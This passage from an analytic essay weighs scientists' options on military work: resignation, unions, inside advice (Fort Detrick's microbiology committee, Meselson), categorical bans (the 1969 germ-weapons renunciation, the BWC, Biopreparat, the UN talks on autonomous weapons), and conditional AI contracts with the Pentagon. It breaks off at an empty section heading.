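In the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons. The 200 signers of the 2024 letter were 5% of DeepMind's staff, which implies a staff of about 4,000. At the survey's rate, more than 1,200 of them would have resigned or threatened to. Three DeepMind employees have said publicly that they resigned over Google's military work since April, which is less than one in a thousand. The petition to Dean asked only for a signature, and its signers amounted to about 6% of a staff that size.

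Much of this gap has innocent explanations. The survey asked about an employer that had decided to build autonomous weapons, while Google's contract only leaves the military free to use Google's models in them. Employees can threaten privately to resign, and some may have left without giving their reasons. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that "a lot of people" who felt strongly about the company's change of position had left. The researchers most opposed to military work may also never have joined Google, or may have left when it changed its principles in 2025.

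Even if a hundred others left quietly for the same reason, the total would be less than a tenth of what the survey suggests. The respondents were imagining a clear decision by their employer, whereas Google's staff saw a weakened principle, then a rumour, then a contract that most of them never read, and no manager asked anyone to build a weapon. Most of the survey's opponents of autonomous weapons also said they would avoid the project themselves, which is barely possible when the project is Gemini.

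### The union bid

DeepMind's London staff have tried to create a way to refuse work without resigning. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, which would make DeepMind the first frontier lab with a union, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The Communication Workers Union said the workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military (AFP, 2026, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*). They also reportedly want the right to abstain from projects that violate their personal moral standards, and have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop improving Gemini.

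A research strike would hurt Google more than scattered resignations would, because many people would stop work at once and the company couldn't replace them quickly. Strikers would also risk less than a lone protester, if the strike were lawful.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides disagreed about which staff the unions would represent, according to Nolan. If the talks fail, the unions can ask a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to order recognition. But an employer ordered to recognise a union has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so talks on military contracts would still need Google's consent.

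A right to abstain would work best for staff whose military work is a separate task. British law lets doctors refuse to take part in an abortion, and the rule works because it is clear when an abortion is taking place. A similar right would let a DeepMind engineer refuse to adapt a model for a targeting unit, but it wouldn't keep her general improvements to Gemini off a classified network, which is what most of the 2026 protesters were worried about.

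## Advising the military from the inside

Unlike scientists who refuse, those who advise the military help weapons makers do their work better. The norm behind this choice is that experts should take part so that they can urge restraint. The argument is that if careful people stay away, officials will take advice from careless ones.

The argument for advising the military from the inside has three premises. Access gives the adviser knowledge that outsiders lack, that knowledge gives her influence over decisions, and the good she does with that influence outweighs the harm done when officials cite her presence as proof that respectable scientists approve.

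The last premise also depends on who would otherwise take the role. If an adviser would stop one bad plan in ten and her replacement one in twenty, only the difference counts in favour of her joining. Fame doesn't settle whether she should join, because officials listen more to a famous scientist but also gain more from using her name.

### The microbiologists' committee at Fort Detrick

In 1955 the professional society of American bacteriologists, which became the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) in 1961, set up a committee to advise Fort Detrick, the Army's germ-weapons laboratory. The committee's founders modeled it on a chemists' committee that already advised the Army. According to Vogel (2021), in *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, they wanted to raise their profession's standing as well as improve the science at Detrick, where many of the society's members worked. Half of the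 society's presidents between 1930 and 1970 had some connection with biological weapons research during their careers.

Few of these insiders wanted to restrain the programme. Walter Nungester, the society's president in 1951, had worked at Detrick during the war. He pushed a resolution through the general meeting asking civil defence officials for more information, then cited it when he told the Pentagon that the country was doing too little to prepare for germ warfare, including offensive use. He used his access and what influence he had to ask for more weapons research. The norm is based on the assumption that advisers want restraint, but people who do are less likely to seek the job or be offered it.

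Committee members needed security clearances, so a president could appoint people to a committee whose work he wasn't allowed to know about. On a visit, each member spent two or three hours with Detrick scientists in his own field, and the group then gave its opinion to the scientific director. William Romig of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had spent five days there in three years, mostly discussing viruses that infect a common soil bacterium. The committee's recommendations included an electron microscope for a laboratory. James Moulder of the University of Chicago, who became chairman in 1967, said that to his knowledge Detrick had never consulted the committee on general policy or on a specific weapon.

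Many members in northern California first heard of the committee in January 1967, when the journalist Elinor Langer mentioned it in *Science*. Alvin Clark of Berkeley, who led the local branch, invited Riley Housewright, Detrick's scientific director and the society's president the year before, to discuss the professional, political and moral sides of biological warfare. Housewright replied that the fund Clark hoped to use was for purely scientific lectures, and privately told a colleague that he saw no point in sending a "sacrificial goat". That May, opponents at the society's annual meeting moved to dissolve the committee and lost by roughly ten to one.

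### The debate of November 1967

Clark's branch held its discussion on 11 November 1967. The main speakers were J. H. Rothschild, a retired general who had directed research for the Army's Chemical Corps, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist.

Rothschild told the audience that civilian advisers, including the society's own committee, reviewed the Army's experiments very carefully. He said that the Army withheld nothing from its advisers, and that it was safer for a society to choose them than for Detrick to pick people who would say what it wanted to hear. But Moulder understood that past chairmen had consulted Detrick's scientific director when drawing up their lists of nominees. He and Romig also said the committee did nothing like the review Rothschild described.

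Rothschild then explained that he had meant all the Army's civilian advisers. Some of the others met every two months, and he considered them essential. His correction supports the idea that advisers with regular access can matter, but it counts against the microbiologists' committee, because he had cited the society's name as a safeguard when other people were doing the reviewing.

Lederberg had few doubts about the advisers' ability, and he admired Ira Baldwin, Detrick's first scientific director, who had gone on advising the Army from the University of Wisconsin. But advisers sworn to secrecy can't ask colleagues about matters outside their own field, as professors normally can. Lederberg imagined a researcher who tests a new strain of dengue virus on ten volunteers, sees them all recover, and orders a large stockpile. No outside virologist could warn him that the strain might behave differently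 in a large population. Lederberg said nobody would dream of developing a polio vaccine that way. If he was right, advisers with classified access gain facts but lose some of the expertise they were consulted for, because that expertise depends partly on talking with colleagues.

Lederberg proposed that countries agree, and write into their own laws, that no microbiological research could be secret. Governments would then find it awkward to run secret laboratories. Rothschild thought the idea had no chance, because states would not accept inspection, and an enemy who knew which germs were in the American stockpile could prepare defences against them. Lederberg answered that Soviet intelligence would find out anyway, so secrecy mainly kept American scientists from criticising the work.

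Lederberg was cautious about moral arguments. He called the special horror of germ weapons irrational, since a machine gun's effects are just as hideous, but thought it would be a mistake to ignore a feeling so many people shared. He said the Army could have advisers but should publish their names and not involve the society.

A member named Dimmick then asked Allen Marr, who wanted the committee abolished, whether his real reason was that he thought biological warfare was wrong. Dimmick said the society should not take a moral stand even if its members disapproved of the work. Marr replied that his beliefs were irrelevant and that he resented the Army exploiting the society to make Detrick look acceptable. Dimmick asked if he would object to advising the Public Health Service, and Marr said it wasn't in political trouble.

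Dimmick's question exposed a weakness in Marr's position. People object to lending their name when they have doubts about the use, so Marr's complaint was probably less neutral than he made it sound. But Dimmick's position wasn't neutral either, because outsiders will see a society's advice to a weapons laboratory as approval. A student newspaper in Chicago had just called Moulder the "chief advisor to Fort Detrick", and he had struggled to convince its reporter otherwise.

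Others objected on narrower grounds. George Hegeman of Berkeley said it was odd for a society with foreign members and branches to advise one country's army. Clark added that the chemists' society had a federal charter obliging it to advise the Department of Defense, but the microbiologists' society had none.

The best case for staying came from members who wanted to make the committee stronger. They proposed including both opponents and supporters of biological warfare, and insisting on several meetings a year and full information. If the Army refused, the society would complain to the president's science advisers. The threat of a public quarrel would have given the committee a kind of influence it had never had, but only if the society was willing to follow through. Moulder doubted that the members could agree on any policy, but he also warned that simply abolishing the committee would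 leave them with no say.

The meeting voted to ask the national society to end the committee. A 1968 resolution by the Northern California Branch of the ASM proposed replacing it with a properly constructed committee, or some other means for the society to deal with the question of biological warfare.

### How the committee ended

Moulder went to Detrick two weeks after the debate and persuaded his colleagues to recommend unanimously that the society dissolve their committee. They agreed for different reasons. Erling Ordal, a former chairman, said the committee had been useful while it advised the general in charge of the Chemical Corps, but Army reorganisations had left it reporting to Detrick's own technical director. Others thought the committee was an embarrassment. Salvador Luria, the society's incoming president, opposed germ weapons altogether.

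In May 1968 the society's executive accepted the recommendation, and Luria presented the decision as an ethical stand in his presidential address. Merrill Snyder of Maryland, a defender of Detrick, protested the next day that "the virus of minority dissent" had infected the society. The members present voted 172 to 58 in favor of restoring the committee.

Luria then apologised and told the society's wider council that he had expressed only his "own personal point of view". He put the question to the council in a ballot that summer, and his side avoided ethical arguments and focused on what was good for the profession. The council voted to end the committee. Vogel reads the episode as a struggle over professional standing, and the two votes support this reading, although different people voted in each.

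The microbiologists could agree to leave only if nobody explained the departure as a judgment on germ weapons, so the government learned little from their withdrawal about what they thought of the programme. The Army also lost almost nothing, since Moulder expected Detrick to get the same advice from the same people as individuals. In early 1970, after President Nixon had renounced germ weapons, the council easily passed a resolution praising his decision. That year the society also declared its support for non-secrecy in research, which was much closer to what Lederberg had wanted.

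### Meselson's two roles

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson combined inside advice with public campaigning. In 1963 he became a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, through which he got a security clearance and visited Fort Detrick. He later recalled an officer there telling him that anthrax was attractive because it cost much less than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason for the United States to give it up, since a rich country with a nuclear arsenal gains nothing from a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries can copy.

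In 1966 Meselson helped organise a petition, eventually signed by thousands of scientists, urging the Johnson administration to stop using chemical weapons such as tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Lederberg told the 1967 meeting that Meselson had asked him to sign, and that he disliked the petition's claim that no lasting line could be drawn between chemical and biological weapons. The government was already using tear gas and was unlikely to stop, so Lederberg wanted to keep the two issues separate and concentrate on biological weapons. Nixon's 1969 decision roughly matched Lederberg's position, since it ended the biological programme and left tear gas and herbicides in use.

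Meselson also spoke at the ASM's 1969 meeting, at the insistence of younger members who were protesting against germ weapons. The organisers estimated that more than 400 people came. Housewright never forgave him, and complained in the early 1980s that Meselson was "not a microbiologist". This was true in the sense that Meselson used bacteria mainly as tools for studying molecules. Unlike many of the society's leaders, he didn't depend on Detrick for grants, students or friends.

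Meselson's clearest success from the inside concerned toxins, poisons that living things produce. Botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium but isn't alive, so officials could class it as a chemical and keep it after Nixon had renounced biological weapons. Meselson knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, and sent him a paper arguing against keeping toxin weapons. In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, however they were made.

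Nobody can say how much the paper mattered, because keeping toxins would have made the November announcement look dishonest, and some officials must have noticed this without Meselson's help. But he raised a specific question while it was still open, with someone who could settle it, and the committee at Detrick never had either advantage. The protests also helped Meselson. According to Vogel, the administration's internal review had concluded that they made germ weapons politically embarrassing, while the weapons offered little military gain.

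### Advice that the public could read

The American Physical Society found a way around Lederberg's objection during the dispute over Star Wars. It convened a panel on directed-energy weapons, lasers and particle beams meant to destroy missiles in flight. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the panel, which included physicists from weapons laboratories. Its members had clearances and received classified briefings, but they wrote their report for publication. The government reviewed the text for secrets, and the society released it in 1987.

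The panel concluded that even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to judge whether such weapons would work. The administration had hoped to decide much sooner. Because the panel published its reasoning, physicists outside it could check the work and members of Congress could quote it. The boycotters could voice doubts about the programme, but they lacked the classified data to support them.

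The study can't have caused Congress's cut to the 1987 budget request, which was voted the previous autumn. Its influence on later budgets is hard to separate from the effects of the deficit and the thaw with the Soviet Union. It does show that an adviser with a clearance can still speak publicly, provided she and the government agree beforehand that she will publish. The panel also had an easier subject than Detrick's advisers would have had. It could state how far a laser fell short without helping anyone build one, whereas a detailed critique of an anthrax weapon might help readers improve it.

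### Cleared staff from AI companies

When OpenAI announced its classified Pentagon deal in February 2026, it said that engineers with security clearances would work with the military and that cleared safety researchers would stay involved. The Pentagon also planned a working group that would include the AI labs. Both arrangements give the labs a way to advise the military from the inside, as the norm recommends.

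AI staff have better access than Romig had. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept, an American news site, obtained by suing the government. They cover the agreements that the Department of Defense signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts provide for two-way information sharing, so the engineers learn what the military is doing and the military learns from them. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department.

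Researchers still face Lederberg's problem. A safety researcher with a security clearance who sees a model making strange recommendations about targets may need help from the colleague who trained it. If that colleague has no clearance, the researcher can't describe what happened. She may be able to reproduce the fault on harmless data and ask about that, but only if she already has a fair idea of the cause.

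Evidence that researchers influence the military from the inside is harder to find. Documents from the same lawsuit show that the department asked OpenAI for a special version of its model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would refuse its requests as rarely as possible, according to The Intercept (2026). The request doesn't show what OpenAI delivered, and there can be good reasons to want fewer refusals, such as a medic needing answers about wounds. But a customer who asks for fewer refusals probably doesn't want engineers to make the model more cautious.

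The department can also choose among advisers. In May 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported, it signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, and left out Anthropic because of the dispute over its safety restrictions. Anthropic had held one of the four 2025 contracts. With seven other suppliers available, an engineer who objects to a use has little bargaining power unless her company's model is far better at it than the others. Her employer also wants the contract renewed, a pressure that Romig, with his five days in three years, never faced.

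Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has defended staying involved with the military. Turner, who resigned over Google's classified deal, has challenged him to name a concession that this involvement has won, and Hassabis doesn't appear to have named one in public. Google reportedly decided to stop bidding for a drone contract, but that limited Google's conduct rather than the Pentagon's. The best-documented change to any of these deals is OpenAI's amendment to its own, which followed public protests by employees and customers.

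Turner's test is fair but not conclusive, because a researcher with a security clearance might have talked an officer out of using a system recklessly, and neither of them could say so. But this means outsiders cannot check the claims made in defence of staying on as an adviser, and officials and companies would make the same claims if the advisers had achieved nothing.

The labs could make those claims easier to check without disclosing operations. Before signing a contract, a company could ask for permission to publish how many objections its cleared staff raised each year and how many the department acted on. When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, he had no right to say publicly that he had resigned over a disagreement. Cleared employees could ask for that right, even if they couldn't describe the disagreement.

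## Banning a whole class of weapon

A scientist who advises an army has to judge each plan it shows her. Under a categorical ban she doesn't, because nobody may make the banned kind of weapon, for anyone or for any reason. If somebody asks a microbiologist to grow anthrax for a bomb, she doesn't have to work out how the army would use it, whether the enemy already has it, or who would take the job if she refused. Her colleagues can judge her conduct without knowing any of this.

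The drawback is that a ban also covers cases where the weapon might be the lesser evil. General Rothschild, who defended the Army's germ research at the 1967 debate, had argued in *Tomorrow's Weapons* (1964) that chemical and biological weapons could be more humane than explosives. In the 1960s the American programme turned towards germs that would incapacitate soldiers instead of killing them. A categorical ban forbids these too, even if Rothschild was right about them, because a plant that can grow a mild germ can usually grow a lethal one.

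### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The United States gave up germ weapons even though Army research had shown by the 1960s that they could be effective in battle, according to Franz, Parrott and Takafuji in *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*. Success depended on careful planning, especially for the weather. By the mid-1950s, a laboratory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, was producing the bacteria that cause brucellosis and tularemia, two debilitating diseases. The programme was small, however, with a budget that reached $38 million in fiscal 1966, well under a tenth of 1% of American military spending.

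On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare, confined research to defensive measures such as vaccines, and asked the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks. He said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. The objection is partly moral, since an epidemic kills people who have no part in the war, and partly military, since a general can't plan a battle around a weapon he doesn't control. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying more bluntly in private that the United States would never use germs, so they were useless as a deterrent, and that it would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

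Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons helps to separate the two motives. Nerve gas also kills horribly, and in March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, causing a public scandal. Yet Nixon promised only not to use lethal gas first and kept the stockpile, because his military advisers thought they needed it to deter Soviet gas attacks. If revulsion had been enough, he would have given up nerve gas too. But a judgment that biological weapons had little use was probably not enough either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep a biological capability, and a president has little reason to overrule them about a cheap programme unless it is causing him political trouble, as this one was through protest at home and embarrassment abroad.

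Nixon's decision about toxins three months later shows a further motive, his concern for presidential credibility. Matthew Meselson, who had lobbied for the ban from inside the government, describes the decision in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. A paper gave Nixon three options: renounce all toxins, renounce only those made by living organisms, or keep them all. Henry Kissinger favoured the second, which would have let the Army keep a botulinum toxin that a chemist had synthesised. Nixon renounced them all. Kissinger later told Meselson that the only part of his memo that mattered to the president was a section on presidential credibility. That section borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* editorial writer, who had asked how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism.

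Meselson reported Kissinger's remark decades later, and it reflects well on Meselson's own memo. It is still plausible, because an exception to a ban is more embarrassing than an exception to a policy of judging each case.

### The treaty and its purpose test

Britain had already drafted a separate treaty on biological weapons, and Nixon endorsed its principles in his 1969 announcement. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in war.

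The treaty contains no list of forbidden germs. A list would have missed any organism bred or engineered later and outlawed vaccine research on every germ it named. The purpose test avoids both problems. A hospital laboratory may hold a vial of anthrax, and a vaccine factory may hold more. But no peaceful purpose would explain a ton of dried anthrax spores, so the quantity is evidence of the purpose. The treaty also covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which rules out the compromise Kissinger had favoured.

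The purpose test is hardest to apply to defensive research. A government may need to make a little of an agent to test whether its gas masks stop it. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, filled it with harmless material, and tested how well it would spread spores. Officials called the work defensive and therefore legal. Critics answered that the exception for peaceful purposes covers germs and toxins but not weapons and delivery devices. The critics have the better reading of the text, but the officials could reply that a copy made for testing is not "designed" for hostile use. A biologist whom the agency asked to help would still have had to judge the project, because the purpose test settles only the clear cases.

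The convention also has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can consult other members or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could accept this because it had already decided it didn't want the weapons, whatever Moscow did. Nixon's advisers thought Soviet cheating would be only a nuisance, since nuclear weapons would still deter a germ attack.

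### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing it. In about 1973 its government set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medicines. Ken Alibek, its deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the work in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). He estimated that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people in the late 1980s, and the whole programme, including military laboratories and other ministries, about 60,000. By comparison, Camp Detrick had about 3,900 people in 1943, according to Franz and colleagues. Many of Alibek's 60,000 were technicians, builders and guards, so the number of scientists was much lower. Alibek also had a reason to make the programme sound large, because he later worked in American biodefence. But Vladimir Pasechnik, another senior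 scientist, had independently told British intelligence about the programme after defecting in 1989.

Secrecy weakened the norm. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, and a microbiologist improving a fermentation process could believe she was helping to make vaccines. Those who knew more had an excuse. Alibek recalls that when he was recruited in the 1970s, a security officer told him about the treaty and said that the Americans had signed it and were lying. He believed it. He could not ask American scientists, and they could not tell him that Fort Detrick had given up its weapons, because they did not know he existed. Secrecy also kept colleagues abroad from disapproving of the work, since they had never heard of it.

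Biopreparat's institutes also offered better pay, imported equipment and foreign journals. Soviet genetics was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose political influence had driven geneticists from their posts until the mid-1960s. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, is said to have persuaded the Soviet leadership to pursue genetically engineered weapons in the early 1970s partly to get money for molecular biology. A biologist who objected could not move to a rival, because the state was the only employer, and people who knew secrets could not easily emigrate. The American professors who signed the pledge against Star Wars had far more freedom to refuse.

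Without inspectors, outsiders took years to establish what was happening. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak, but they had no right to visit, and some well-informed scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team that interviewed families in the city and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow band downwind of the plant.

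Inspections might not have exposed everything, because the fermenters in a weapons plant look much like those in a vaccine plant. Inspectors would have had a better chance of recognising a weapons plant by the quantities it could produce. Alibek describes a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, built to produce 300 tons of dried anthrax in a wartime mobilisation, far more than any vaccine programme needs.

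Governments later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States withdrew its support. Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association, which he says assumed, without asking its members, that inspections would harm them. Roy Vagelos, the head of the drug company Merck, told him over lunch that he would have welcomed verification, because a drug's price has little to do with how a factory makes it and visitors would learn few valuable secrets. Vagelos was only one executive, however, and the American government separately argued that the proposed inspections would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work. The chemical industry, by contrast, supported inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help design them, according to Statecraft, partly because chemical companies wanted to repair their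 reputation.

The norm against biological weapons survived the Soviet Biopreparat program better than the treaty's enforcement did. The Soviet government lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk for thirteen years instead of defending a right to make anthrax, and no government since has openly claimed a right to germ weapons. Governments that break a stable norm can be expected to deny it, though the norm did little for the people of Sverdlovsk.

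### Why physicists got no such ban

Physicists tried to get nuclear weapons banned. In 1946 Oppenheimer helped write an American report proposing that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Based on the report, the American government made a proposal to the United Nations, offering to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

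The next attempt was to ban a weapon that didn't exist yet. In October 1949, weeks after the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went furthest, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and asking the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. In January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered the work to go on. Fermi then spent part of that summer at Los Alamos doing calculations for the bomb. Without a ban, even a physicist who thought the weapon evil had to decide for himself whether helping his government was worse than leaving the problem to others.

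Nixon could renounce biological weapons in 1969 because the United States still had nuclear weapons. It had no similar substitute for nuclear weapons, which it relied on to deter larger Soviet armies in Europe. Its stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. Arms control therefore limited the weapons instead of banning them. The 1963 test ban ended American, British and Soviet tests everywhere except underground, and later agreements capped the numbers of missiles and warheads. The last of these caps, in the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, but the taboo against using nuclear weapons has outlasted them.

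None of these limits makes designing a warhead unprofessional. A physicist at Livermore could campaign for the test ban and still design warheads. When the United States stopped testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories turned to computer simulation and recruited physicists for that work.

Most of the world's physicists are already under a categorical ban on making nuclear weapons, but it depends on their nationality. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids all but five of its members to make them, and international inspectors check their nuclear plants. A German who designs a warhead is helping her country break the treaty, while an American who does so is doing government work, so a profession with members in both countries can hardly treat the act as disgraceful in itself. In 2017 more than 120 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, which took effect in 2021. None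 of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it mostly binds physicists whose governments weren't going to build a bomb.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Its most recent protocol dates from 2003.

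In 2026 the talks seemed close to a breakthrough. In September, government experts agreed on a joint text, which Diemer's (2026) *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* called a first success. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to ask the CCW to begin negotiating an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. Løvold's (2026) *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The vote overstates support for a ban, because an instrument can be a set of voluntary guidelines. Fewer states wanted binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous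 weapons* (2026), that count includes states merely open to negotiating one.

The CCW's members met from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to start negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. Delegates first replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", which was presumed to be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three the text contained neither.

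The final text gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. States will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold's disappointment is predictable because he works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the wording explains why the chair's optimism seems misplaced. Because the group works by consensus, any member, including Russia and the United States, can stop it from agreeing on binding rules in 2028.

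The American delegation preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Israel also opposes binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). China's position is less clear. In 2018 it told the CCW that it favoured banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous weapons, and it has since defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. It did not vote against the October resolution.

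After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". These remarks are much weaker than a ban, because even a commander who releases a drone swarm without seeing its targets is arguably involved. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

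### Which conditions of 1969 are present

| What helped in 1969 | Germ weapons then | Autonomous weapons in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The leading military power could do without the weapon | Yes, because it had nuclear weapons | No |
| Few people's careers or budgets depended on it | Yes | No, and spending is growing |
| The weapon was cheap enough to help weaker enemies | Yes | Yes, for small drones |
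| Inspectors or colleagues could recognise the forbidden thing | Partly, by purpose and quantity | Rarely |
| The public disliked it | Yes | Yes, in polls |
| Other governments wanted a treaty | Yes, and Britain had a draft | Yes, about a hundred |

Autonomous weapons most fully meet the conditions of public opinion and support from other governments. Løvold reports that 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons in a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October. The institute campaigns for such a treaty, but an earlier Ipsos poll across 28 countries also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons.

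Military usefulness is the most important difference. Armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, as The Straits Times reports, and the Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack without a pilot has an advantage. American generals in 1969 could point to no comparable success with biological weapons. The order of events also differs, since Nixon gave up biological weapons before the treaty, which then followed easily, while the Geneva talks are seeking a treaty before any major military power has given up anything.

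The low cost of autonomous weapons could still persuade Washington to support a ban. Meselson had argued that a rich country gains nothing by showing poorer ones how to make a cheap strategic weapon, and small armed drones are already eroding the advantage of expensive tanks and ships. But Meselson was trying to stop a weapon before it spread, and drones have already spread. American officials also expect their country to lead in AI, so they have a reason to think autonomous weapons will favour it.

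The purpose test can separate a vaccine from a weapon because only the weapon has a hostile purpose, but it doesn't work for autonomous weapons, since autonomous and remotely piloted drones are both meant to kill. A treaty would have to distinguish them by human control instead, which inspectors can't determine from the hardware because the two drones may differ only in software. Quantity doesn't help either, because anyone with one copy of a targeting program can make more.

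A narrower class might be easier to ban. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, and Stop Killer Robots wants the same. This ban would still allow missile defence. It would also make it clearer to engineers what to refuse, since software that learns to recognise human bodies as targets has few innocent uses on a weapon. It would be unclear whether the ban covered a drone attacking an occupied vehicle, but this class is probably the best candidate for a categorical rule.

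States that want such a rule can also negotiate it outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW produced weak limits on land mines, and Canada then organised separate talks that led to a ban the next year without the United States, Russia or China. The land mine treaty forbids its members to help anyone else make the weapon, and requires them to punish violations by people on their territory. If Britain joined a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, DeepMind's engineers in London would have a law to cite when they refused such work, and Google would have to ask its lawyers whether supplying a general-purpose model without limits counts as help.

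## Selling AI to the military with conditions

No treaty limits autonomous weapons yet, so a developer that wants to limit how a military uses its model has to write the limits into a contract. Conditional supply means selling a product to a military for general use while ruling out certain uses. The developer helps with most of the military's work, which Rotblat would not have accepted. In return it gets a contractual right to object, which Fort Detrick's advisers never had.

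Physicists and biologists had little experience of selling to the military with conditions, and the nearest precedent comes from the drug industry. In 2016 Pfizer barred wholesalers from reselling seven of its drugs to prisons for use in executions. It could enforce the rule fairly well because someone has to deliver every vial. Some states used drugs from small pharmacies that mix their own, so the rule kept Pfizer out of executions but didn't end them. An AI lab also has rivals who may sell without conditions, and its conditions are harder to enforce because it delivers a model once and the army can then send the model millions of requests.

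### The contracts of July 2025

The July 2025 contracts, according to the text Biddle obtained, called for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" anywhere in the armed forces. That purpose is broad enough to include choosing targets. The prototypes became the basis of the tools the military now runs on its classified networks. The government blacked out much of the text before releasing it, so the public can't tell what limits the contracts contain.

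Even the parties have disagreed about the terms of one contract. An updated version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the Pentagon agreed to remove the phrase. That may well be true, although The Intercept had asked only for final documents and none of those it received was marked as a draft. An engineer at the company has little chance of finding out what terms she is working under if the government's own lawyer can't say which text is the contract.

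### Three sets of terms

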